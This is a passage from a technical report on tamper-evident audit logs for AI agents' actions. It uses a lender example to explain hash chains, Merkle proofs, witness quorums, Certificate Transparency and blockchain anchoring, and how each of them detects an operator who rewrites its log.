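| Signed hash of previous record | No | Yes | Yes |

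Birkholz and colleagues require the recorder to wait until the conversation ends, or reaches a set point, before signing. Until then, anyone with write access to the record can alter it undetected, which is a serious limitation for an agent that works for days.

The unprotected header can contain a summary with the agent's vendor and the session's start time, so that readers needn't open the full record. Anyone can change this summary without breaking the signature. The start time and the times of individual messages are optional in the signed part, so a record could follow the format and have its only date in the unprotected header.

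An entry's date can also be ambiguous even when its signature is valid. In the February version, Birkholz and colleagues described numeric times as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. A program that read milliseconds as seconds would place an entry from September 2026 more than 50,000 years in the future. The August version uses milliseconds in both places.

In Sharif's format, each event is linked by hash to the one before and can be signed, but has no position number. Without the optional signatures, the log is as weak as any other linked only by hashes. The August version requires systems that EU law classes as high-risk to write a record before they change anything outside themselves. A field in the record marks it as written beforehand, but a dishonest recorder could write the record afterwards and sign the same claim.

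Emirdag's format is closest to the formula above because its signature covers the operator, agent, position, time, previous record and content. The operator signs each record, and an independent log service checks the order before accepting it. An optional field can refer to a signed statement of intent from the person or organisation the agent acts for, and this statement could contain the head of credit risk's approval.

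None of the three formats has a standard entry type for corrections. The lender could define its own type for e6 under Emirdag's rules, or put the correction in a general-purpose event in the other two. But a reader's software would have to be programmed to treat e6 as a correction. A program that checked every signature but ignored e6 would accept the log as valid and give A's score as 612.

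## Linking entries with hash chains and Merkle trees

Suppose the lender's recorder signed each entry's content and time but nothing that linked it to other entries. An administrator could then delete e3, and the other seven signatures would still be valid because they don't depend on it. An attentive reader might ask why the lender approved applicant B with a score of 615 when the threshold was apparently still 640, but couldn't show that an entry was missing.

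Signed position numbers would expose the gap, but if the recorder had signed two versions of e3, the numbers wouldn't show which one came before e4.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. This is the field pᵢ in the signature formula given earlier. The chain's value after entry i is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. Each hash is an input to the next, so h7 depends on all eight entries.

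An administrator who tampers with e3 breaks the chain at a specific place:

- **Editing:** if the threshold in e3 changes from 600 to 620, the hash of e3 no longer matches the h3 stored in e4.
- **Deleting:** if e3 disappears, e4 comes straight after e2, but it contains h3 where a reader expects h2.
- **Reordering:** if e3 and e4 swap places, e4 again contains h3 where a reader expects h2.

The administrator could write the expected hash into e4, but this changes e4, so e5 would need a new hash, and so on up to e7. Each changed entry would also need a new signature, which the administrator can't make.

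The verifier in *aiAuthZ* recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break as a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor hash or a row that doesn't match its own hash. The type of break is a clue to what happened. If someone edits e3 without updating its hash, the verifier reports a mismatch in e3, but if they also recompute e3's hash, it reports a wrong predecessor hash in the next row.

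Deleting entries from the end of the log doesn't break the chain, because every link points backwards. If the administrator deletes e6 and e7, the remaining six entries still form a valid chain, and A's corrected score is gone. A reader could expose the deletion with only the 32 bytes of h7, provided that the lender had signed them.

The chain's other weakness is that checking a single entry can require processing many later ones. To show that e3 belongs to a chain ending in h7, the lender must send h2, e3 and everything from e4 to e7, so the reader can recompute h3 to h7. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that a reader can't skip any of the entries in between. In a log of 80 million events, checking a randomly chosen one would take 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB at their 20 bytes per hash.

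This doesn't matter to a regulator that downloads every new entry anyway. *The Merkle Mountain Belt* (2025), a paper on data structures for blockchains, explains that someone who follows a chain and goes offline for a while has to process only the entries they missed, however long the chain is. The burden falls on people like applicant B, who want to check only one entry.

### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree makes that check cheap by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left. For the lender's eight entries it looks like this:

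```
                  r8
            /            \
         c0                c1
       /    \            /    \
     b0      b1        b2      b3
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   a0  a1  a2  a3    a4  a5  a6  a7
   |   |   |   |     |   |   |   |
   e0  e1  e2  e3    e4  e5  e6  e7
```

The root, r8, depends on every entry. The rules come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites:

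- **Leaf:** aᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ eᵢ)
- **Inner node:** H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch covers the largest power-of-two number of entries below that total. With six entries, the left branch, c0, covers e0 to e3, and the right branch, b2, covers e4 and e5. The root is r6 = H(0x01 ‖ c0 ‖ b2), the value in the checkpoint that the lender sent to the regulator on 30 September.

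Without the prefixes, an inner node could pass for an entry. The node b1 would be H(a2 ‖ a3), which is also the leaf hash of an entry containing the 64 bytes a2 ‖ a3. The lender could present a log of four such entries with the same root as the real log of eight. The fake entries would look like random bytes, so they would stand out among readable loan records but not in a log that publishes only hashes or encrypted content. With the prefixes, the leaf hash of a2 ‖ a3 is H(0x00 ‖ a2 ‖ a3), which differs from b1.

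A reader who knew that the log had eight entries would also reject the version with four. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes a tree for small connected devices. The tree uses no prefixes, so a reader of the log needs to know how many entries it has.

Prefixes don't resolve every ambiguity. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents whose older logs filled an odd-sized level of the tree by duplicating its last node. A log with entries a, b, c therefore had the same root as one with a, b, c, c. In the lender's case, a log that ended at e6 would have the same root as one that contained e6 twice. Both copies are leaves, so prefixes can't distinguish the two logs. New NovaFabric logs use the tree of Laurie and colleagues instead, and the verifier rejects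 any log entry that gives a root without the tree's size. The recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues also duplicates the last leaf. A checkpoint's signature should therefore always cover both the size and the root.

### Proving that e3 is in the log

An inclusion proof is the list of hashes a reader needs to get from one entry to the root. For e3 in the eight-entry log, the lender sends the entry, its position and three hashes: a2, b0 and c1. The reader then computes:

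1. a3 = H(0x00 ‖ e3)
2. b1 = H(0x01 ‖ a2 ‖ a3)
3. c0 = H(0x01 ‖ b0 ‖ b1)
4. r8 = H(0x01 ‖ c0 ‖ c1)

The reader uses the position to determine which side each hash goes on. If the result equals the root in a signed checkpoint for eight entries, e3 is in that log at position 3. The three hashes take up 96 bytes.

If someone has changed the threshold in e3 to 620, a3 will differ, and so will every value above it. To hide the change, the forger would have to find other values for a2, b0 or c1 that produce the same root, which would mean finding a collision in the hash function.

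The proof covers only e3. If the administrator had overwritten e5 in the database, the lender could still send the old c1, and the reader would not notice the change. Crosby and Wallach consider it safe to skip entries in this way because the damage is discovered as soon as anyone asks for e5, but it stays hidden until someone does.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The regulator has r6 from 30 September. Suppose the lender signs a second checkpoint on 31 October, with a size of eight and the root r8. The regulator wants to know whether the first six entries are still the same but doesn't want to download them again. A consistency proof answers this with three hashes: b2, b3 and c0. The regulator makes three calculations:

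1. H(0x01 ‖ c0 ‖ b2), which must equal r6
2. c1 = H(0x01 ‖ b2 ‖ b3)
3. H(0x01 ‖ c0 ‖ c1), which must equal r8

The same c0 and b2 go into both roots, so e0 to e5 are identical in both logs. The remaining hash, b3, covers the new entries e6 and e7. If the lender had backdated e3 in October, the new log would have a different c0. The lender would then fail the first check if it sent the new c0, or the last check if it sent the old one.

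A consistency proof detects truncation only if the log is cut below a size that somebody has recorded. If the lender cut the log to five entries, it could not produce a proof from size six. But if it dropped e6 and e7 on 20 October and then added other entries, the October checkpoint would still be consistent with the September one.

### How the proofs grow

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂(n) hashes for a log of n entries. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂(n)⌉ + 1 hashes. The table compares inclusion proofs with hash chains, assuming 32-byte hashes and, for the chain, an entry halfway along.

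| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof | Hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 bytes | 128 bytes |
| 10,000 | 448 bytes | 160 kB |
| 1 million | 640 bytes | 16 MB |
| 1 billion | 960 bytes | 16 GB |

Zhang chose a tree over a chain for this reason and reports the same proof size, 448 bytes, for 10,000 entries. The format used to store or send a proof can make it larger. In experiments by Yağız and colleagues, proofs that also had 14 hashes averaged 1,006 bytes.

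A reader who already has the whole log can recompute its root fairly quickly. Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured 1.36 seconds to compute the root from a million stored leaf hashes, and about 1.9 seconds including the database. The project never met its earlier target of 200 milliseconds and withdrew it. A shorter check would have been faster, but only the full recomputation tests every stored hash, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili recommends running it as a scheduled audit. The regulator can recompute the root every night, while applicant B checks a single entry with a 640-byte proof.

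### Crosby and Wallach's measurements

Earlier designs for tamper-evident logs used hash chains or similar structures, and auditors had to read everything between two versions of the log to compare them. Crosby and Wallach assumed an untrusted logger, clients who send it events, and auditors, at least one of whom is honest. After each event, the logger signs a commitment, equivalent to a checkpoint, and the client passes it to the auditors.

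They required a property they called historical consistency. If a valid consistency proof connects two commitments, and valid inclusion proofs show event X at position i under the first and event Y at position i under the second, then X and Y must be the same event whenever i is in the part both logs share. Their history tree achieves this because the logger can rebuild the root of any older version by treating all later events as empty. The tree of Laurie and colleagues is essentially the same but handles incomplete branches differently.

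To test the design, they collected four million events from 13 servers in their department over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. An inclusion proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with 800 MB for the chain. The average exceeds the 864 bytes predicted by the rule above, partly because each node in their tree carried 20 bytes of searchable attributes beside its 20-byte hash. Consistency proofs took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes, depending on how far apart the two versions were.

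The tree added 13.6 GB of storage to 14.0 GB of events. The logger could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for the newest five million events, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events chosen from the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. Those speeds are for one processor core in 2009, with SHA-1 and a short signing key that would not be acceptable now. The proof sizes are less dated because they depend mainly on the shape of the tree.

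The searchable attributes could also stop an operator from leaving e6 out of its index of corrections. In Crosby and Wallach's method, each leaf would have a flag showing whether the entry is a correction, each inner node would be flagged if anything below it was, and the hashes would include the flags. For the lender's log, a request for all corrections would return e6 along with the unflagged nodes a7, b2 and c0. The reader could recompute the root from these and confirm that no other entry was flagged. A dishonest recorder could still leave the flag off a correction when writing it, and only someone who opened that entry would find out.

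Crosby and Wallach insist that none of this works without regular checks, because a log operator who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular commitment can tamper with the events it covers.

### Signing every entry or only checkpoints

One signature on a checkpoint covers every entry under its root. An operator could therefore leave individual entries unsigned to save computing time and storage, but this would change what a single entry can prove.

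An inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint link an unsigned entry to whoever signed the checkpoint. For a lender with one recorder, that is enough to show that the lender committed itself to e4. A signature on e4 would be easier for applicant B to keep, since it takes 64 bytes with Ed25519, a common EdDSA scheme. But the signature would remain valid if the lender deleted e4 from the log. Only the inclusion proof would show B that e4 was in the log the regulator sees.

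Attribution is harder when several devices send entries to one log. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) studies this for industrial machinery, where devices regularly report the state of their software to a central controller. Each device protects its reports with a MAC, and the controller signs only checkpoints. Since the controller also knows the MAC key, it could have written any of the reports itself, and a checkpoint doesn't show whether it did.

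The solution gives each device a series of secret keys in which hashing any key gives the one before it, so Kⱼ₋₁ = H(Kⱼ), though the actual formula also includes a fixed label. The device publishes K₀ at the start and uses Kⱼ to add a second tag to report j. It reveals Kⱼ only after a signed checkpoint covers the report. Anyone can then hash Kⱼ back to K₀ and check the tag. The controller couldn't have forged the tag before the key was revealed, because it didn't have Kⱼ, and it can't change the report afterwards, because the checkpoint fixes it. Each check takes 2.95 microseconds if an auditor goes through the reports in order.

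An earlier version of their checkpoint listed only the range of report numbers for each device, such as 1 to 5. The controller could drop report 3, put something else in the tree and still declare the full range, and every count would be correct. The current version includes a separate root for each device's reports, which the device can check against its own copies.

Das and colleagues also measured how much computing time checkpoints save. If one checkpoint covers k reports, the cost per report is:

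cost(k) = C_mac + C_leaf + (C_sign + C_write) / k

C_mac is the time to compute the MAC and C_leaf is the time to add the report to the tree, together 2.81 microseconds. C_sign is the time to produce a signature, and C_write is the time to force the data onto the disk so that it survives a power cut. The tests ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

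| Cost per report | A signature for every report | One checkpoint per 4,096 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Without forcing data to disk | 306.2 µs | 3.40 µs |
| Forcing data to disk with each signature | 4,354 µs | 4.96 µs |

The disk write took more than 16 times as long as the signature, so an operator that has to save every entry to disk immediately gains little by signing less often. Saving less often risks losing entries. Das and colleagues tested a device with 64 reports per checkpoint, and interrupting it between checkpoints lost 22 reports in one case and 34 in another. The system flagged both losses but couldn't recover the reports.

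Checkpoints have a clearer advantage in storage. With 64-byte signatures, signing each of a million entries takes 64 MB, while signing once per 4,096 entries takes about 16 kB. The gap widens with post-quantum signatures, which are much larger. But the saving is smaller for anyone who keeps a single unsigned entry as evidence, because they must also keep the inclusion proof and the checkpoint.

The main drawback of signing only checkpoints is the delay. If entries arrive at rate r, an entry can go uncovered for up to k/r. An agent that acts once a second, with a checkpoint every 4,096 entries, would leave up to 68 minutes of actions unsigned. Until the next checkpoint, anyone who can edit the stored log could change those entries without contradicting a signature. If the lender signed a checkpoint only at the end of each month, e6 would stay uncovered from 5 to 31 October.

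Some designs reduce this exposure by combining hash chains with Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues link each entry to the previous one as the recorder writes it, then build a Merkle tree over each batch. Their full system, which also publishes the batch roots, adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed mandates, combines a hash chain with periodic signed and timestamped Merkle roots. Between roots, the chain fixes the order of new entries only for someone who already has the latest hash.

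Certificate logs deal with the delay by giving the submitter a signed timestamp when they accept a certificate. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate to the log, and the log's operator has broken it if it can't later provide an inclusion proof when the submitter asks. The lender could give applicant B such a receipt with the decision, but it would then have to sign once for every application again. Crosby and Wallach suggested a method for busy periods that needs fewer signatures, in which the logger waits briefly and answers several clients with one signed commitment. They estimated that signing one commitment in 16 would raise their prototype's speed from 1,750 events a second to about 17,000.

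A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day can sign every entry as it writes it and publish a checkpoint every hour. At the speed Das and colleagues measured, 1,000 signatures would take about a quarter of a second. Signing only checkpoints makes more sense for systems that record thousands of events a second. Their operators should set the interval between checkpoints by how many minutes of unsigned history readers can accept.

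## Stopping the operator from rewriting its own log

The lender holds the signing key, so it can rewrite its log and still leave every signature valid. Suppose it had promised its regulator never to set the approval threshold below 610, and in November it wants e3 to show 610 instead of 600. It changes e3, recomputes the chain through e7, re-signs those five entries and signs a new checkpoint, all in well under a second. Someone who first downloads the log after that can check every signature, link and root without finding anything wrong.

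The regulator's checkpoint of 30 September exposes the change, because the first six entries of the rewritten log no longer give the root r6. Anyone can recompute the root and see that the lender signed two incompatible histories. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for the checkpoint format, forbids a log from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one. The regulator can therefore take the two checkpoints to court as evidence, although the lender might answer that someone stole its key.

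### Split views

A lender that plans ahead can get round this check by keeping two logs from 15 September. In the first, for customers, e3 lowers the threshold to 600, and in the second, for the regulator, e3 lowers it to 610. On 30 September and 31 October, the lender sends the regulator checkpoints from the second log, along with a valid consistency proof. It gives applicant B a valid inclusion proof for e4 from the first log.

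The regulator and applicant B could expose the fraud by comparing checkpoints, because they would find two roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the lender. But a regulator who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one from the lender will never notice. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft specification for logs that operators keep themselves, explains that an operator with two versions of a log can pass the consistency check on each. Applicant B also has no obvious way to find other readers to compare checkpoints with.

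### What a witness checks

A witness makes the comparison on everyone's behalf. For the checkpoint of 31 October, it works like this:

1. The lender sends the witness the new checkpoint for eight entries, the size of the previous checkpoint (six), and the consistency proof (b2, b3 and c0).
2. The witness checks the lender's signature.
3. It looks up the last checkpoint it accepted for this log and confirms that the size was six and the root was r6.
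4. It verifies the consistency proof.
5. It saves the new checkpoint, signs it together with the current time, and returns the signature.

If the lender then submits a checkpoint from its other log, the third or fourth step fails and the witness refuses to sign. Mih requires the witness to treat such a failure as evidence of tampering, "never as an error to be retried". In the fifth step, the witness needs to save before it signs, because if it signed first and crashed before saving, it could sign a conflicting checkpoint after restarting.

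The witness sees only a few hashes, never a loan application. This protects privacy and keeps the witness's workload small. *tlog witness*, a specification for how logs and witnesses communicate, is meant to let one witness serve many logs that rarely change. But a witness can't supply a missing entry or check an entry's content. Its first signature on a log also provides little assurance, because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one.

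Witness signatures can also expose an old copy of the log, such as one from the hosting service that ends at e5. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to building a small public log, Valsorda recommends that anyone monitoring a log check the times on the witness signatures. His server publishes a checkpoint at least once a day, even when it has no new entries. If the lender did the same, the regulator could reject any checkpoint whose witness signatures were more than a day or two old.

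### How many witnesses must sign

A single witness isn't enough because it can confirm only the version it saw. The lender could show one log to one witness and the other log to another. Readers therefore need a quorum rule, which sets how many of the known witnesses must have signed a checkpoint before readers accept it.

Suppose there are n witnesses and a checkpoint needs signatures from k of them. The lender wants signatures on two conflicting checkpoints. Let A be the set of witnesses that sign the first and B the set that signs the second. Each set has at least k members, and together they contain at most n different witnesses, so the number that sign both is:

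|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ 2k − n

An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so every witness in the overlap must be dishonest. If at most f witnesses are dishonest, the lender can't succeed as long as:

2k − n > f

With five witnesses and a quorum of four, any two checkpoints share at least 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 signers. The rule tolerates two dishonest witnesses, because at least one of the three shared signers must then be honest and would not sign conflicting versions of the log. Three dishonest witnesses could defeat it by signing both versions. The lender would show a different version to each of the two honest witnesses, giving each checkpoint four signatures.

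A higher quorum gives more protection against fraud but makes the log easier to stop. With five witnesses, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Minimum overlap | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A dishonest witness can sign conflicting versions of the log or refuse to sign at all. To tolerate f witnesses that might do either, the number of signatures required, k, must be greater than (n + f)/2 and no greater than n − f, where n is the total number of witnesses. This is possible only if n is greater than 3f. Four witnesses with a quorum of three can tolerate one dishonest witness, and seven with a quorum of five can tolerate two.

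Readers can require different numbers of witness signatures. If applicant B requires signatures from k₁ of the n witnesses and the regulator requires k₂, the two sets of signers share at least k₁ + k₂ − n witnesses. If B accepted two of five and the regulator accepted three of five, the sets might not overlap, and the lender could show each of them a different log without corrupting any witness.

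### Witness networks in 2026

Users of Sigsum, an open-source system for publicly logging signed checksums, choose a policy that lists the accepted logs and witnesses and sets the quorum. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) gives three out of five as a simple example of a quorum, and one of Sigsum's test policies requires two out of three. By the formula above, neither tolerates a single dishonest witness, though both keep working when a witness is offline. Requiring four of five, or all three, would protect better against dishonest witnesses but tolerate fewer offline ones.

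The formula also assumes that witnesses act independently. Sigsum's first policy for real use has three witnesses run by three companies, but the companies share a parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness. An operator that could influence the parent might get all three signatures. For the same reason, Mih counts a witness run by the log's own operator as only a copy of the log.

Other networks were still being built in the first half of 2026. In April, transparency.dev listed development and staging (rehearsal before real use) witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, which was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page also lists a staging witness and a testing witness that the company promises to support until December 2029. A lender that wanted five independent witnesses for a legally important log would probably have to recruit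 some itself, such as universities, auditors and consumer groups.

### Certificate Transparency

Public logs already help hold certificate authorities to account. These are the companies that vouch, by issuing a certificate, that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers rely on these certificates when they connect to sites. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might issue a certificate for the lender's website to an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the lender can look for any that it didn't request.

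The authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp promising to include the certificate. The logs publish checkpoints, which Certificate Transparency calls signed tree heads. Independent monitors download the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. They also alert website owners to unexpected certificates.

Browsers give the authorities a reason to take part. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the browser rejects a publicly trusted certificate that comes with too few promises. When the promises are inside the certificate, as they usually are, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and a longer-lasting one needs them from three. The logs must have at least two different operators, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. An outdated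 browser gives less protection because Chrome stops enforcing the policy if its list of logs is more than 70 days old.

Chrome also monitors the logs. It requires them to be available 99% of the time and correct 100% of the time, and its engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

The browser verifies the log's signed promise to include a certificate but doesn't normally request an inclusion proof. A log could sign a promise and leave the certificate out, and only later auditing would reveal it. Valsorda notes that newer kinds of log have their users check inclusion proofs directly and give stronger protection against split views. Certificate logs are starting to adopt some of this. According to transparency-dev's *Releases*, logs that run the TesseraCT software can now publish checkpoints signed by witnesses.

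AI logs have no equivalent of the browser to enforce logging. Chrome blocks websites whose certificates haven't been logged, but a loan refusal takes effect whether or not the lender logs it. A bank that buys loans from the lender could insist on an inclusion proof for each approval. Refusals aren't sold, so a regulator would have to require lenders to log them.

### One flipped bit

The failure of the certificate log Yeti 2022 shows how strictly such a system holds an operator to what it has signed. On 30 June 2021, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer computed the root of the log's first 65,569,149 entries and found that it didn't match the root the log had signed. Ayer describes the failure in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (alt-c, 2021).

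The fault was in entry 65,562,066. In a message to the mailing list for such incidents, Andrew Ayer compared the entry's correct hash with the one in the tree and found that a single bit differed, making the first byte b6 instead of b7 in hexadecimal. DigiCert, the log's operator, confirmed that it had signed the root after the bit changed.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log. To match the signed root, it would have needed a certificate that hashed to the incorrect value, which nobody can feasibly construct. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have meant signing two conflicting checkpoints. Chrome stopped counting new promises from the log on 21 July 2021. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, however, O'Brien (2021) found no evidence that DigiCert was to blame and suggested that a hardware fault or a cosmic ray had caused the error.

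Websites kept working because their certificates also had promises from other logs. alt-c lists seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users either. The lender in the example has only one log, so the same accident would leave it with a permanent mismatch that looks like tampering. The lender could reduce this risk by recomputing the root from the stored entries on a second machine before signing each checkpoint. If it still signed a wrong root, it would have to close the log, explain why, and start a new one.

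### The SCITT architecture

Certificate Transparency handles only certificates. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, released a general version as RFC 9943, the architecture on which Emirdag's format for AI agents is built. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define four main parts:

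- **Issuer:** whoever makes and signs a statement. In the example this is the lender, and the statement could be e3.
- **Transparency service:** the organisation that keeps the log of signed statements.
- **Registration policy:** the rules a statement must meet before the service accepts it, such as who may submit and which fields the statement needs.
- **Receipt:** the service's signed proof that the statement is in its log.

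To register e3, the lender sends it to the service, which verifies the lender's signature, applies the policy, adds e3 to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's verification key can check the receipt offline. The specification gives an example receipt for position 7 in a log of eight entries, which contains three hashes. In the lender's log, the equivalent receipt would be for e7 and would contain a6, b2 and c0.

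The service must log its registration policy too, and apply the most recently logged version. Otherwise it could quietly relax the rules for a favoured customer. Auditors can replay the log and check whether each statement met the policy in force when the service accepted it.

With this division of labour, the lender can't rewrite e3 without the service's help, and the service can't forge e3 because it lacks the lender's key. They could still conspire to show different logs to different readers, known as a split view. The specification requires the log to rule out split views but lets the service choose how, for example with special hardware, agreement among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services, so that more organisations would have to conspire.

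Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". A lender, as issuer, can still register false statements, only those that suit it, or statements made much earlier. Unless the policy specifies otherwise, a statement's position in the log may not show when the issuer made it. Their specification therefore advises readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust, much as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates.

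Registering every entry means sending it, or at least its hash, to another organisation. Mih proposes that the operator keep its own log and register only the checkpoints. If the service treats a checkpoint like any other statement, registration shows only that the checkpoint existed by a certain time. To detect a rewritten history, the service must also compare each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted, as a witness does.

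### The Agent Flight Recorder

Another option is to put each checkpoint's root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder for AI agents that does this. For each action, it saves what the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed as a result, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task.

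Each batch of events in the recorder's hash chain, 100 by default, is called an epoch and has its own Merkle tree. The recorder combines the tree's root, M_t, with the previous epoch's value:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

A small program on the blockchain stores only R_t, a hash of the previous value, the epoch's number, the sender's address and the time. To check an event, someone recomputes the path from the event to R_t, compares the result with the stored value, and checks that no epoch is missing. If the same sender submits two values for one epoch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

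The recorder signs only the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, not individual events, so until then no signature ties an event to the operator.

#### What it caught

For the tampering tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions, and also created split views, which they call forks. They added one layer of protection at a time.

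| Attack | No hash links | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split view | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No unaltered log failed the checks. The 90% means that the chain caught changes at nine of the ten positions, since it can't protect its last event. It would have caught nearly all changes at random positions, but an attacker can choose the position and will often want to hide the last event.

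The Merkle trees closed this gap because the verifier compared each event with the hash saved when the epoch ended. This works only if the attacker can't change the saved hash. An operator that controlled the whole machine could rebuild the trees as well, so the last column is the relevant one for the lender's rewrite of e3. The test shows that the software works as designed, but the rates don't estimate how often real fraud would be caught.

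#### What it cost

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with about 20 for a plain text log. Most of the increase came from the hash chain. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because every hundredth event also required preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. The recorder could do this work in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

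These timings come from artificial workloads on one computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. That supports the claim that the overhead is small, though 38 events are weak evidence of the overhead on a busy system.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on a test blockchain and measured the computing work the network would charge for. They then projected the price on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a secondary blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum and charges much less. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one per second.

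| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Secondary blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The projection assumes that Ethereum's currency is priced at $2,500 and that network fees are fixed, but both change constantly. At the same rates, a lender that anchored once an hour would pay about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and about $20 on the secondary blockchain.

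The recorder's structured fields also made investigations easier. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's fields returned just that one. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, and they compared the recorder with a plain log, so investigators who already have good tools might gain less.

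### Choosing whom to trust

A timestamping service is the simplest form of anchoring. The lender sends it the hash of a checkpoint, and the service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. This would stop the lender from claiming in November that it had signed a different checkpoint in September. But the service doesn't compare checkpoints, so the lender could have both of its logs timestamped on the same day.

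| Method | What readers must trust | What an operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | The service states the right time | Get timestamps for two conflicting logs |
| Quorum of witnesses | At most f witnesses are dishonest | Open a second log under another name |
| Transparency service | The service shows everyone the same log | Withhold entries, or conspire with the service |
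| Public blockchain | The chain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it | Use a second account, or delay anchoring |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth the cost when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral organisation, as with the two companies in their delegated-task scenario. They accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor.

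They also describe the blockchain as needing no prior agreement, which is only partly true. Readers still have to know which program and account on the blockchain belong to the operator, which the operator has to publish elsewhere. A lender with two accounts could anchor a different log from each. Witnesses have the same weakness, because they compare only checkpoints that carry the same log name. Mih concedes that witnessed checkpoints can't show that a log is the operator's only one. For a lender with a known regulator, a quorum of witnesses seems better, since the regulator can require one official log and could act as a witness itself.

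A blockchain anchor also can't restore a log that the lender deletes, because it preserves only the root.

### The rewrite window

Outside checks protect an entry only from the moment an independent party accepts a checkpoint that covers it. Until then, the operator can change it, delete it or give it an earlier date, and sign the new version. If checkpoints are at most Δ apart and acceptance takes at most δ, this rewrite window lasts no longer than:

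W = Δ + δ

With hourly checkpoints and witnesses that answer within a minute, the lender would have at most 61 minutes to change e3. With monthly checkpoints, it could have a month, even though the recorder signs each entry as it writes it. The lender can have less time to change a particular entry if an outsider already has a signed copy. For example, it couldn't safely change e4 after giving it to applicant B.

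The Flight Recorder anchors after a fixed number of events, so its window depends on how busy the agent is. At one event per second, 100 events take 100 seconds. The lender's log has eight entries in six weeks, and at that rate it would take about 17 months to reach 100. A log with few entries therefore also needs a time limit between anchors.

An operator could also deliberately extend the window by postponing a checkpoint while it decides what to change. Mih requires an operator that publishes checkpoints to declare the maximum interval between them, so that witnesses can recognise a late one. The operator also mustn't claim that entries newer than the last witnessed checkpoint have any outside protection. Someone still has to watch for missing checkpoints, and a delay doesn't prove tampering, because a blockchain outage or a broken server can also cause one.

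## What happens when a signing key is stolen or its algorithm is broken

A thief who copies the lender's signing key can sign an entry with any position, date and content, and it will verify like a real one. The thief can also sign checkpoints or start a second log in the lender's name, from any computer, as long as readers accept the key. An intruder might use the key to rewrite the entries that describe the break-in, and a competitor might publish a forged e1 in which the lender approves a discriminatory model.

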